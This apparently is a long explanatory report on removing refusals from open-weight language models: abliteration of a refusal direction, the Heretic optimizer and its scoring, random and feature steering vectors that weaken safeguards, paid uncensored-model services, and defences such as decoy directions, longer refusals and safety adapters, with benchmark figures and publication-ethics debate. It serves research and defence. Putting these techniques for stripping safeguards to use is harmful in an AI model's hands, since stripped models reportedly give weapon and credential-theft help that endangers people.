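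It is unclear how much harm the extra models do, because an attacker needs only one capable model. They matter most if abliteration makes the best new models lose their refusals sooner than they otherwise would. Upload counts can't show whether that has happened.

The data requirement looks like a bigger advantage than the price. Someone has to write or collect harmful answers for fine-tuning, but this method uses harmful requests, which anyone can find in a public safety test. Arditi and colleagues took theirs from collections including AdvBench and HarmBench, and Labonne took his from the material that Zou and colleagues had released with GCG. Test data that researchers published to measure safeguards was thus used to remove them. But fine-tuning doesn't strictly need harmful answers. Hartford only had to delete refusals from an existing dataset, and Arditi and colleagues cite findings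 by Qi and colleagues and others that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards.

Abliteration also takes less skill, at least when someone else has prepared the code. Labonne's readers could run his notebook without understanding the algebra, but a new model may still need extra work. *I bet abliteration's cost was sloppy implementation*, another LessWrong post, describes applying the researchers' code to a model with 27 billion parameters. The author needed only one high-end graphics processor, but first had to write an adapter because the model handled attention differently from the older ones. Writing an adapter would stop a beginner but not a competent programmer, and tools such as Heretic now automate much of the process.

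The damage to the model depends on how carefully someone does the edit. Labonne found that his abliterated model did worse than the original on every benchmark he tried. He recovered most of the loss with further training, which took nearly seven hours on six graphics processors. Labonne had picked his direction by reading the answers to four test instructions, while Arditi and colleagues had screened theirs for side effects, which may explain part of the difference in damage. The LessWrong author criticizes another popular script for calculating only one direction and never checking whether removing it harms the model.

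### The decision to publish

In their ethics statement, Arditi and colleagues accepted that the method "marginally lowers the bar for jailbreaking open-source model weights", because it is simpler than fine-tuning and needs no examples of harmful answers. But they concluded that it didn't substantially alter the risk of releasing open-weight models, since people already knew that fine-tuning could remove the safeguards. They also thought the risk of misuse was fairly low with the models of 2024 but could become significant as models improved.

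This was a reasonable judgement about someone who could already fine-tune a model. It gives less weight to the tutorials, libraries and finished models that other developers then made from the result for people who could neither fine-tune a model nor write the edit themselves. Withholding the researchers' code would not have been enough to prevent this, because the edit is one line of algebra that a competent programmer could write from a description.

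The finding would also have been difficult to publish without the attack. To show that refusal depends on the direction, the researchers had to carry out the attack, by removing the direction and seeing whether the model complied. The Collaborations Pharmaceuticals team could report their search for poisons and keep the molecules secret, but an interpretability result of this kind has no equivalent detail to withhold.

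Someone else would probably have found the refusal direction before long. Arditi and colleagues note that by mid-2024 other groups had weakened safeguards by removing small sets of neurons, used steering vectors to bypass refusals, and found internal representations of harmfulness. The paper may therefore have done little more than hasten abliteration.

Models have become far more capable since then, which has increased the possible harm from each misuse, h in the expression. Arditi's view in 2026 is less settled than the ethics statement. "I honestly feel a bit torn," he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. A Taiwanese news article based on the interview, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), reports that he wants a middle way between models that their developers control completely and models with almost no restrictions. He would like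 researchers to work on ways for users to customise a model without removing all of its safeguards.

That is difficult because, as Joad and colleagues found, simple changes along one direction affect warranted and unwarranted refusals together. The same edit can therefore help both a user who wants fewer pointless refusals and a user who wants help with a crime. The researchers also found finer features inside the model, some shared by all kinds of refusal and others specific to one kind. Developers might eventually use the specific features to adjust one kind of refusal without changing the others, though attackers could presumably use them too.

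Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, is more concerned about distribution than about the method. Stokel-Walker reports that Woodward sees obvious risks in freely distributing stripped models, even though determined criminals could make their own. On this view, Hugging Face's hosting decisions in 2026 matter more than the researchers' decision to publish in 2024.

### Defences built on the finding

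Developers can also use the refusal direction to defend models. In refusal-feature adversarial training, they delete the direction while training the model to refuse, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. This makes most sense as protection against jailbreaks, since at least some of them work by suppressing the direction. Deleting the direction imitates the effect of a jailbreak, so the developer doesn't have to search for a new one at every training step.

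*LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks* (Voss, 2026) describes a more recent defence against abliteration, Decoy Direction Optimization, which three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published in September 2026. Developers apply it by editing a finished model's weights. The edit is meant to make the usual calculation identify the wrong direction, so that deleting that direction leaves the refusals in place.

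In the researchers' tests on Llama 3, the standard attack succeeded 85% of the time without the defence and 1.8% with it. The attack's success rate with the defence stayed below 10% across six model families. Optimising the defence also takes 30 to 450 times less compute than optimising defences that require training, so compute requirements shouldn't stop developers from using it.

Heretic did better against the defence than the standard attack did. The defence cut Heretic's success rate from 88.7% to 18%, still ten times the standard attack's rate on Llama 3. Heretic searches for edits that work instead of relying on one fixed calculation, so a decoy is less likely to defeat it. A tool designed to get around decoys might do better still. The jailbreak defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well until attackers adapted. An attacker who has the weights can keep trying in private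 for as long as they like.

Even at 18%, the defence could be worthwhile. It would frustrate casual users who run a ready-made tool once and give up, and it might force volunteers to spend more time on each model. But the developer has to apply it before release, and some developers of open-weight models may not want to. Hiding the refusal direction also doesn't necessarily stop fine-tuning, which people were using to remove refusals before anyone had found the direction.

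## Heretic, an optimizer that automates the removal of refusals

Anyone who abliterated a model by hand had to choose a direction, decide how strongly to remove it from each layer, and judge whether the result still worked. In 2025 the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free program that makes these choices by trial and error. It combines the refusal direction, sets of harmful and harmless prompts, and the AutoML optimizer Optuna, all of which other people had already published.

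### The two numbers Heretic minimises

Heretic edits a model, scores the result and uses the score to choose its next edit. One part of the score is the number of harmful prompts that the model still refuses, which Heretic counts by searching the answers for phrases typical of refusals, such as apologies. The other part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the edit has changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. A stronger edit usually removes more refusals but also disturbs more of the model's other behaviour, so Heretic looks for edits that keep both numbers low.

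If P(i) is the probability that the original model chooses token i next, and Q(i) is the edited model's probability for the same token, then

KL divergence = the sum, over all tokens i, of P(i) × log(P(i) / Q(i))

The result is 0 if the two models agree exactly, and it grows as they move apart. Heretic compares only the first token of each answer and averages over the harmless prompts. Suppose that a user asks for the capital of France and that the answer can begin in only three ways (the numbers are invented):

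| First word | Original model | After a light edit | After a heavy edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| "Paris" | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| "It" | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.09 | 0.63 |

For the light edit, the sum is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2), or 0.24 − 0.08 − 0.07 = 0.09. All three openings can lead to the right answer, so a model with a high divergence has changed but has not necessarily got worse.

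People who removed refusals by hand relied on experience to find an edit that was strong enough but not too strong. Once both goals are expressed as numbers, Optuna can search for that edit automatically, adjusting far more settings than a person would have the patience to tune. Heretic's developer writes in the documentation that "anyone who knows how to run a command-line program" can use it. So even the people whom Tse and colleagues class as ordinary users can now edit a model's weights.

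### Heretic's figures and independent tests

Weidmann compared Heretic's version of Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, with two versions that other developers had abliterated by hand:

| Version of Gemma 3 12B | Refusals out of 100 harmful prompts | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97 | 0 |
| First hand-made version | 3 | 1.04 |
| Second hand-made version | 3 | 0.45 |
| Heretic | 3 | 0.16 |

All three edits removed the same number of refusals, but Heretic's changed the model least. The comparison favours Heretic somewhat, because it searched for an edit with low divergence from the original model, while the other developers may have had other goals. According to the same documentation, Heretic takes about 45 minutes to process an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one consumer graphics card.

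Independent tests gave less consistent results. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) tested Heretic and three other tools on 16 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Heretic worked on all 16, and the next most compatible tool worked on 11. But the eight models that Young measured in detail still refused between 2 and 54 of 100 prompts after Heretic was applied, with divergences from 0.04 to 1.65. StableLM 2 12B refused the most, despite a divergence ten times that of Weidmann's Gemma. Some of the apparent refusals were answers with a warning attached. In a check of 900 answers, the phrase search counted 72% as answering the request, while a separate classifier counted 96%.

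Young also measured how the edits affected the abilities of three of the models. Heretic lowered their scores on school mathematics by 7.8 percentage points on average, compared with less than 0.3 points for each of two simpler tools. Most of the loss came from one model, Yi 1.5 9B, whose score fell from 70.9% to 52.1%. General knowledge scores fell by less than one point on average. But Young didn't compare the tools at equal levels of refusal removal, so the simpler ones may have done less damage because they removed fewer refusals.

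A second study, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), tested whether refusals are harder to remove from newer models. Young ran Heretic 2.0 on an older and a newer model from each of four families, and on a pair of smaller models. This version's default method, Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, adjusts parts of the model directly instead of looking for a refusal direction. It makes their output for harmful prompts more like their output for harmless ones, while trying to leave the output for harmless prompts unchanged. Weidmann had reported that removing a direction worked badly on the latest models and that the new method did better.

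Young tested the edited models on 972 harmful prompts, nearly all new to Heretic, and used a separate model as the judge. The table shows how often the larger models refused. The column for direction removal gives the most effective of three such methods on six of the eight models.

| Model and year | Unedited | Direction removed | Arbitrary-Rank Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B (2024) | 76.8% | 3.9% | 6.1% |
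| Qwen3.8 27B (2026) | 89.9% | 14.0% | 40.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B (2024) | 88.3% | 45.2% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 89.3% | 40.4% | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B (2025) | 83.2% | 3.6% | 13.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B (2025) | 84.1% | 65.0% | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small (2024) | 55.7% | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (2025) | 73.6% | 4.0% | 4.2% |

Refusals weren't consistently harder to remove from newer models. On Olmo 3.1, direction removal worked poorly and the new method worked well, while the reverse was true for Qwen3.8. An attacker can try both methods and keep whichever version of the model refuses less. For every model tested, that version's refusal rate was below 27%.

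These are also cautious estimates of what an attacker could achieve, because Young limited the number of attempts and the amount of divergence. Volunteers had already published versions of Qwen3.8 27B and Olmo 3.1 32B that refused only 1.4% and 0.7% of the same prompts, with average ability scores within a point of the originals. Each figure in the table comes from a single search, so it could easily be inaccurate. When Young repeated the searches on the smaller models, the refusal rate typically changed by about 9 points and in one case by 25.

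Most of the edits did little harm to the models' abilities. Across 42 edited models, the average score on five standard tests changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. But the divergence that Heretic minimises didn't predict which models would get worse. One variant of the edit kept Gemma 4 31B within Young's limit on divergence but lowered its score on a programming test by 53 points. Comparing whole answers, not just first tokens, was a better way to detect the damage. Someone who relies on Heretic's two numbers could therefore badly damage a model without knowing it, so expertise still helps with checking the result.

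A model that no longer refuses isn't necessarily useful to a criminal. A second judge classified only about three quarters of the non-refusals from the larger edited models as harmful. Young also cites an experiment by David and Gervais in which removing a direction raised a model's unsafe compliance from 10% to 47% but its score on security tasks only from 46% to 50%.

### Adoption and paid services

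*Heretic and the new reality of modifiable AI safety* (2026), a commentary for security managers, observed in March that the tool was gaining users quickly. According to the documentation from before version 2.0, other people had made and published "well over 1,000" models with Heretic. Stokel-Walker reports that by July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". Weidmann himself estimated that two thirds of the uncensored models on the site came from Heretic. If that was right in July, Heretic accounted for roughly 4,300 of the tagged models.

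Heretic gives attackers less additional help than those numbers suggest. Volunteers were removing refusals from popular models without it, as the hand-made versions of Gemma 3 show, and a person who downloads a stripped model gains little from a lower divergence. Heretic helps more with models that no volunteer has stripped, such as one that a company has fine-tuned for a specialised task.

Heretic also makes takedowns less effective, because a casual user who can no longer download a model with its refusals removed can make one in under an hour if the original model is small enough for their computer.

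Companies now sell access to versions of the largest models with their refusals removed. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes a startup that launched such a service in September 2026. Its models include a modified version of GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Customers send requests to the startup's servers, so they don't need a powerful computer or any knowledge of abliteration. Mills reports that, in tests, the startup's models have produced code for stealing saved passwords and instructions for growing dangerous pathogens.

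The startup's website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, markets the service to security testers, content moderation teams, researchers and defence contractors. The service offers customers audit logs and rules that restrict what their staff can ask. Some of these buyers have a real need for it, because a normal model may refuse a security tester's request to write an attack.

A hosted service is easier to police than a program on someone's computer. It has an owner, a payment system and servers that a court could order offline, much as a court did with pirated copies of Cobalt Strike. The company can also close the account of a customer who asks for help with a weapon. But the website advertises "zero retention" by default, which presumably means the company doesn't keep customers' requests. If so, investigators would have little to examine after a crime.

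### Censorship or safeguard

Weidmann's documentation describes "safety alignment" as another name for censorship, and Heretic's website advertises models that "always follow your instructions". On this view, a language model is a tool, and its owner should decide how to use it.

Young's results support part of that case. The edits significantly reduced wrongful refusals of harmless prompts in 41 of the 42 models. Young had argued in a 2025 paper that refusals also get in the way of security testing, research on bias and fiction with violent themes. In the same paper, Young called a safeguard "not a security mechanism but a speed bump" if anyone with a tutorial can remove it.

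Refusals still slow some people down, though, and critics of stripped models worry about those people. At a conference in November 2026, George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, said that frontier capability was now available to anyone "regardless of intent, with no guardrails". He told Stokel-Walker that abliterated models were "certainly problematic". CrowdStrike sells protection against such threats, but others share the concern. According to Mills, West Point's Combating Terrorism Center has warned that abliteration can remove the guardrails from almost any open-weight model. In a May 2026 test by the *Financial Times* and Alice, an AI safety group, removal tools took less than ten minutes to strip the guardrails from Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. The edited models then gave answers about chlorine gas and ricin.

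The two sides mostly have different refusals in mind. The censorship argument is persuasive when a model refuses to write a crime scene, but much less so when it refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen. Heretic counts both as refusals and is designed to remove them.

The tool also helps defenders. Researchers use it as a standard attack for testing new safeguards, and a developer could run it on a model before release to see how long the refusals last. Young recommends that such audits use at least two kinds of removal method and repeat each search, because a single run can make a weak safeguard look strong.

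That research put more stripped models into circulation. Young published most of the models from the 2026 study, arguing that fixed copies let others repeat the tests and try new defences. Young also pointed out that similar models were already available, which was true for every original model in the study except OLMo 2 32B, for which Young could find no public abliterated version. Downloading Young's versions of that model requires logging in and sharing contact details, but approval is automatic, and Young acknowledges that the requirement doesn't limit who can get the weights.

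### Weights that resist the edit

Several groups have tried to make refusals harder to remove. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues suspected that abliteration works because refusals are so short and alike, which concentrates them in one direction. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), they trained three small models to refuse at greater length, with a neutral overview of the topic, a clear refusal and an ethical explanation. They then removed the refusal direction from the ordinary and the retrained versions:

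| Model | Ordinary: refusals before and after | Retrained: refusals before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

Retraining lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge by about one point. The attack then damaged two of the three retrained models more than their ordinary versions, which suggests that refusal had become more entangled with the models' other abilities. An attacker would have to accept a worse model or find a better edit. The results are strong, but the models are small and old, and Abu Shairah and colleagues tested only the removal of a single direction. Heretic can vary its edit from layer to layer, and its newer method doesn't need a direction.

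Tamper-resistant training addresses a different attack: it is meant to make a model's safeguards survive later fine-tuning by someone else. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports bypassing two such defences without fine-tuning, either by removing the refusal direction or by supplying a cooperative opening for the model to continue. According to Young's summary, abliteration had success rates of 79% to 98% against defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 99% against the undefended model. The attacker in that test tried 96 variants and kept the best.

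Other defences try to mislead the attacker about where the refusal direction is. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026) proposes replacing the activations that trigger refusal with random-looking substitutes. The defence also edits the parts of the model that read those activations so that they respond to the substitutes and the model still refuses.

Decoy Direction Optimization, which Heretic partly overcame, adds a false signal instead of hiding the real one. It rewrites a few little-used parts of the model so that harmful prompts produce large activations in harmless directions. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, also tested an attacker who recalculates the refusal direction after each removal. That attack succeeded up to 65% of the time against the decoys, and only slightly less often, 58%, against the best defence that requires retraining.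 Neither figure covers attackers who fine-tune the model.

Young also describes a defence by Mark Russinovich, who accepts that attackers will remove the refusals and instead makes most of the stripped model's answers to dangerous requests false. The false answers could waste an attacker's time, especially if the attacker doesn't know enough to spot the errors. They could also mislead a legitimate security tester, who would have no warning that an answer was wrong.

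All the reported abliteration tests of these defences used attacks that look for a refusal direction. Young warns that such defences may no longer work against methods like Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, and recommends testing them against it. The decoys and aliases seem most vulnerable, because they disrupt a calculation that Arbitrary-Rank Ablation doesn't use.

Developers can also act earlier, during the training that gives a model its knowledge. Young cites a study by Agnihotri and colleagues in which a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, resisted abliteration best after a full programme of safety measures during this stage. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data protects in a different way, because Heretic can make a model willing to answer but can't supply facts the model never learned.

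Filtering dangerous documents out of the training data doesn't stop an attacker who already has them from pasting them into the prompt. A developer also can't filter out ordinary programming knowledge without making the model worse at programming, so filtering is more promising against biological weapons than against cyberattacks.

### After the repository closed

Weidmann's GitHub repository for Heretic became a read-only archive on 28 November 2026. Within days, other developers were continuing the project from a copy. They didn't need permission, because the licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the program. Young had already published a modified version for the November study.

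Closing a repository may still slow a tool's development if nobody else maintains it. New models often have new designs, and Heretic's early documentation lists some it couldn't yet handle, including hybrids like those Young later edited with version 2.0. But copies people have already downloaded still work on every model they worked on before.

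## Steering vectors used to weaken safeguards

Unlike Heretic's edits, steering vectors leave a model's weights unchanged. Developers can use them to make a model more honest or have it answer in a particular format, for example, without paying to retrain it. But studies from 2025 and 2026 found that steering can also weaken refusals, sometimes unintentionally.

### Adding a vector at run time

At a chosen layer of the model, the software replaces the activations x with

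x′ = x + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets its strength. If a positive α produces more of some behaviour, a negative α produces less of it. The simplified example used earlier for abliteration shows both effects. The refusal direction was (0.6, 0.8), a question about treating nerve agent poisoning had the activations (2, 1), and a request to make the poison had (5, 5). With α = 5, the medical question becomes (2, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5), so the model refuses it as if it were the request for a weapon. With α = −5, the request for a weapon becomes (2, 1), and the model answers.

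Abliteration removes everything that points along the refusal direction, while steering adds or subtracts the same amount for every request. The coefficient α sets this amount, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense. Steering stops when someone switches it off, but abliteration persists in every copy of the modified model.

Much of the published work on finding such vectors belongs to representation engineering, an approach that Andy Zou, the lead author of the GCG paper, presented with other researchers in 2023. They compared a model's activations on contrasting inputs to find directions for broad traits such as honesty, then used those directions to monitor or change the model's behaviour.

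Steering vectors can also come from sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each position in the list is called a feature and tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as Python programming. Every feature has its own direction in the activations, which anyone can use as a steering vector. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters. The interpretability company Goodfire has released a sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B.

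### Random vectors

Even a random steering vector can weaken a model's refusals. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered three models with 1,000 random vectors each and gave them 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Without steering, the models complied with none of the requests. With a random vector, Llama 3.1 8B complied 4.6% of the time on average and Qwen2.5 7B 3.8%. The judge counted incoherent answers as safe, and the researchers kept the vectors weak enough to do little damage to the models' general knowledge.

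The researchers then steered Llama with 1,000 features from Goodfire's autoencoder and again got 4.6%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the features acted on a later layer, where random vectors have less effect. In a test on a single request, with the layer and strength matched, features produced compliance rates 1 to 4 percentage points higher than random vectors did. The most effective features represented harmless ideas such as "brand identity". Of the 1,000 features, 817 made the model comply with at least one of the 100 harmful requests, but the best feature worked on only 35.

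These results reduce the share of the danger that comes from publishing interpretability research. Someone who can steer a model could get some harmful answers with a random number generator, even if nobody had ever found the refusal direction. If each vector works on a given request with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

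At Llama's average success rate of 4.6%, 15 attempts would have about a 50% chance of producing at least one success. But the rate varied from 13% for fraud to 0.1% for economic harm, where the chance would be only 1.5%. Korznikov and colleagues also combined random vectors into more general ones, which raised compliance about fourfold on average but did worse than single random vectors on one model.

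Precise knowledge still helps an attacker a good deal. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CRaFT*, compared several attacks on Gemma 3 1B, including one of their own that relies on published interpretability tools for that model:

| Attack on Gemma 3 1B | Attack success rate | Second judge's rating of the answers (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 0.53 |
| GCG | 12.1% | 0.65 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.9% | 0.60 |
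| Earlier method using autoencoder features | 41.4% | 1.37 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 57.4% | 2.90 |

The ratings suggest that removing the refusal direction produced many answers of little use, and that the newer tools produced better ones. But another method based on autoencoder features succeeded only 8.0% of the time, so the tools don't help everyone who uses them. Gemma 3 1B is also a very small model with little dangerous knowledge. For larger models, an attacker would compare these methods with Heretic, which requires no understanding of features.

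### Developers who weaken their own safeguards

Steering can also help attackers who can't steer a model themselves, because a company that steers its own model may make it easier to jailbreak. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested this with three older open-weight models from the Llama and Gemma families. They made two vectors from harmless data. One was meant to stop the models from refusing harmless requests, and the other to make them answer in JSON, a machine-readable format. Both vectors worked as intended. In Gemma 7B, for example, the first cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the second raised the share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%.

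The vectors also made the models less safe. When the researchers sent 400 harmful requests without any jailbreak, the compliance vector raised Llama 3 8B's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector raised Llama 2 7B's from zero to 11.5%. Automated jailbreaks that used only prompts worked better too:

| Jailbreak method against Llama 2 7B | Harmful requests | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
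|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 88.75% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

The compliance result is unsurprising, because Xiong and colleagues made that vector by calculating a direction for refusal and reversing it. The JSON result is more worrying, because a developer who changes the format of the answers would have no obvious reason to run safety tests afterward. The JSON vector's effect with PAIR was two extra requests out of 50, but the CoP test was much larger.

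Xiong and colleagues found that both vectors changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of an answer, where a model normally starts either to apologise or to help. A model that begins with a JSON bracket skips the apology, much like one that GCG has made to open with a compliant phrase.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, offer a different explanation. They steered six models with vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness, and combined the steering with simple jailbreak templates. Depending on the trait, the attack success rate rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. Models became less safe when the vector pointed partly against the refusal direction and safer when it pointed partly along it. In every model except the smallest, which has 3 billion parameters, this overlap accounted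 for at least 85% of the variation between vectors under one of the templates. Removing the overlapping part from the vectors reduced their effect on safety.

Korznikov and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no overlap between their harmful features and the refusal direction. Both groups may be right about their own vectors. Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 entries, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Random vectors must therefore weaken refusals some other way, perhaps by disrupting the calculations that lead to a refusal. A sycophancy vector is much more likely to overlap with refusal, because refusing a request usually displeases the person who made it.

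If Li and colleagues' explanation holds for most vectors that developers use, the damage should be repairable. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* describes a way to find the part of a vector that harms safety and remove it while preserving the intended effect. Xiong and colleagues reduced the damage by including harmful prompts in the data they used to calculate the vector. They also recommend repeating safety tests whenever a developer changes the vector, the layer where it is applied or its strength.

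Xiong and colleagues justified publication by arguing that the weakness exists whether or not anyone discloses it, and that developers may be deploying weakened models without realising it. This argument is stronger here than it was for *Claudini*'s attack code, because a developer who reads the study can fix the vector for every user at once, while an attacker learns only that some services may be easier to jailbreak and can't easily tell which.

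### Who can steer a model

Steering a model requires its weights or a hosted service that offers steering to customers. People with the weights can already weaken its safeguards through abliteration or fine-tuning, so steering adds little. This is true even of some of the most harmful vectors. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3.5 27B to write insecure code, then used the difference between the two models' activations to steer the original. The original had refused almost all harmful requests, but with steering it gave harmful answers in all 16 categories tested, and did so more often overall than the retrained copy. But an attacker would have to retrain the model to make this vector, and could instead train it to comply with harmful requests.

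A hosted service lets people use steering even if they couldn't set it up themselves. Goodfire offered one for Llama 3.1 8B that let customers strengthen or weaken individual features. Korznikov and colleagues chose the "brand identity" feature, left the service's settings at their defaults and got harmful answers to two test requests, one for a scam e-mail. In some answers the model began with a disclaimer but then complied.

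The provider of such a service would find it hard to block the dangerous vectors, because a reviewer would have no reason to object to a feature such as "brand identity". Testing each feature on a few harmful requests wouldn't be enough, since a feature that made the model comply with one request usually failed on others. The provider could cap the steering strength, screen requests and answers, and close the accounts of customers who keep asking for harmful material. Screening is probably the most useful measure because it doesn't depend on knowing which vector caused the problem.

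### Directions that strengthen refusals

Activation probes, simple classifiers like the one Ifebi and colleagues used, help defenders detect harmful requests. A probe often calculates a score w · x, where x is the model's activation and w is a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding a steering vector v with strength α changes the score by α(w · v), so a vector that makes the model treat a harmful request as harmless may also keep the probe from detecting it. A developer can avoid this by running the probe on the prompt at a layer before the one where the vector is added. Xiong and colleagues found that such a probe was highly accurate at layers throughout the models they tested.

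Circuit breakers, which Zou and others introduced in 2024, apply representation engineering during training. The method trains a model to redirect the activations that lead towards a harmful answer, so that the model stops partway or produces nonsense.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, use a refusal direction to repair models. Companies often download a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model without knowing how much of the original's safety training has survived. Han and Takahashi calculate a direction from the original model and use it to adjust the weights of the fine-tuned versions. Unlike steering, this is a lasting edit, though the user can detach it. It changes a block of weights W to

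W′ = W + λv(vᵀW)

where v has a length of 1 and λ sets the strength. The edit multiplies whatever those weights write along the direction by 1 + λ. With λ = 0.2, the setting for their main tests on small models, the signal becomes 20% stronger. With λ = −1 it disappears, which is abliteration.

Han and Takahashi tested the adapter on fine-tuned versions of several models. These are the average scores out of 100 for two of the groups, where higher is better:

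| Score | Llama 3.2 1B versions, before → after | Qwen3.5 27B versions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests | 50.9 → 59.3 | 52.7 → 58.3 |
| Resisting requests for cyberattacks | 56.1 → 59.1 | 66.6 → 69.6 |
| Accepting harmless requests | 30.0 → 27.9 | 41.1 → 33.5 |
| General ability | 7.3 → 7.3 | 43.0 → 40.5 |

The adapter made both groups safer, but the larger models also refused more harmless requests, and their average over the four scores fell slightly. The size of these changes is uncertain because all three judge models agreed on only 22.4% of the answers, and using just one judge could turn a gain in safety into a loss. Han and Takahashi also didn't test the adapter against attackers who adjust their methods to get around it.

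### Whether withholding vectors helps

Reversing the sign turns the adapter into an attack, so Han and Takahashi want developers to treat its vectors as "controlled dual-use objects". They plan to release the vectors in stages, after a review for misuse. They also plan to publish the code that calculates the vectors.

Their timings suggest that restricting access to the vectors would achieve little. For a model with 1 to 2 billion parameters, the calculation takes one or two minutes on a single graphics processor that was already several years old. If the time rises in proportion to the model's size, a 27-billion-parameter model would take about half an hour, though it would need more memory. An attacker needs the model's weights to use the vector, and anyone with the weights can calculate it. The release of SafetyLock, an earlier method that steers fine-tuned models towards refusal, had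 already included directions and the data for calculating them.

Withholding steering vectors that weaken safeguards would stop only people who can apply a vector but can't run a script to compute one, and most of them could instead download a model with its safeguards already removed. It might make takedowns slightly more effective, because a vector for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 8 kilobytes and can be pasted into a forum post, while a stripped copy of the model takes up about 16 gigabytes and needs a host. Defenders wouldn't lose much, since they can run the same calculation, although a company without the staff to check for side effects would benefit from an adapter that someone else has tested.

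The case for restriction is stronger for materials that are expensive to reproduce. Few attackers could train the interpretability tools that Kim and colleagues' attack requires. But researchers need those tools to study models, and attackers can use abliteration without them.

Withholding a vector would be most useful if a company let customers steer a closed model with their own vectors. Customers couldn't calculate a refusal direction without the model's weights, so a leaked one would give them something new. But they could still try random vectors, so the company would need to screen the model's answers anyway.

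## HarmBench, a safety test used to measure stripped models

HarmBench is the best-known test of how often a model refuses harmful requests. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released it in February 2024 with researchers from several universities and Microsoft to help people compare attacks and build better defences. Developers who train models to refuse can use it to check the results, but so can hobbyists who strip those refusals out. Makers of stripped models now quote HarmBench scores as proof that their edits worked.

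### A common test for attacks and defences

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers on automated jailbreaks, so nobody could tell which attack worked best. Even a minor choice like the length of the answers a model wrote before scoring could change an attack's success rate by up to 30%, and the papers used different lengths.

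HarmBench standardises how models are tested for harmful behaviour. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve an image. The other 400 are 200 plain requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text and 100 contextual requests, which come with background material such as a profile of a voter the model is asked to mislead. An attack turns each behaviour into one or more prompts, the model writes answers up to a fixed length, and a judge decides whether each answer exhibits the behaviour. For most behaviours, the judge is a version of Llama 2 13B that the researchers fine-tuned for the job.

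HarmBench tested 18 attacks, including GCG, on 33 models and defences. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, though none of the attacks worked on all of them. Larger models were no harder to break than smaller ones from the same family.

HarmBench also introduced a defence that ran GCG repeatedly during training and taught a small model to refuse the resulting prompts. GCG then succeeded against this model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B, which had been one of the most resistant models. The defence helped less against attacks that didn't resemble GCG.

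Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) went further towards openness with *JailbreakBench*, which has 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic, and a public archive of attack prompts and the models' answers. They complained that many researchers withheld their attack prompts, which made the results impossible to reproduce, and they want people who submit new attacks to add their prompts to the archive. They argue that developers can train models on the archive, and report that Google's Gemini 1.5 team was among the benchmark's early users.

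An archive like this gives attackers more than HarmBench's list of behaviours does, because it includes wording that has already worked. However, the developer of a closed model can block that wording. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, later decided to withhold the attacks in its own jailbreak test.

### Compliance scores as advertising

The maker of a stripped model wants the high attack success rate on HarmBench that a developer tries to avoid. According to a September 2026 report, a derivative of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, complied with all 320 prompts.

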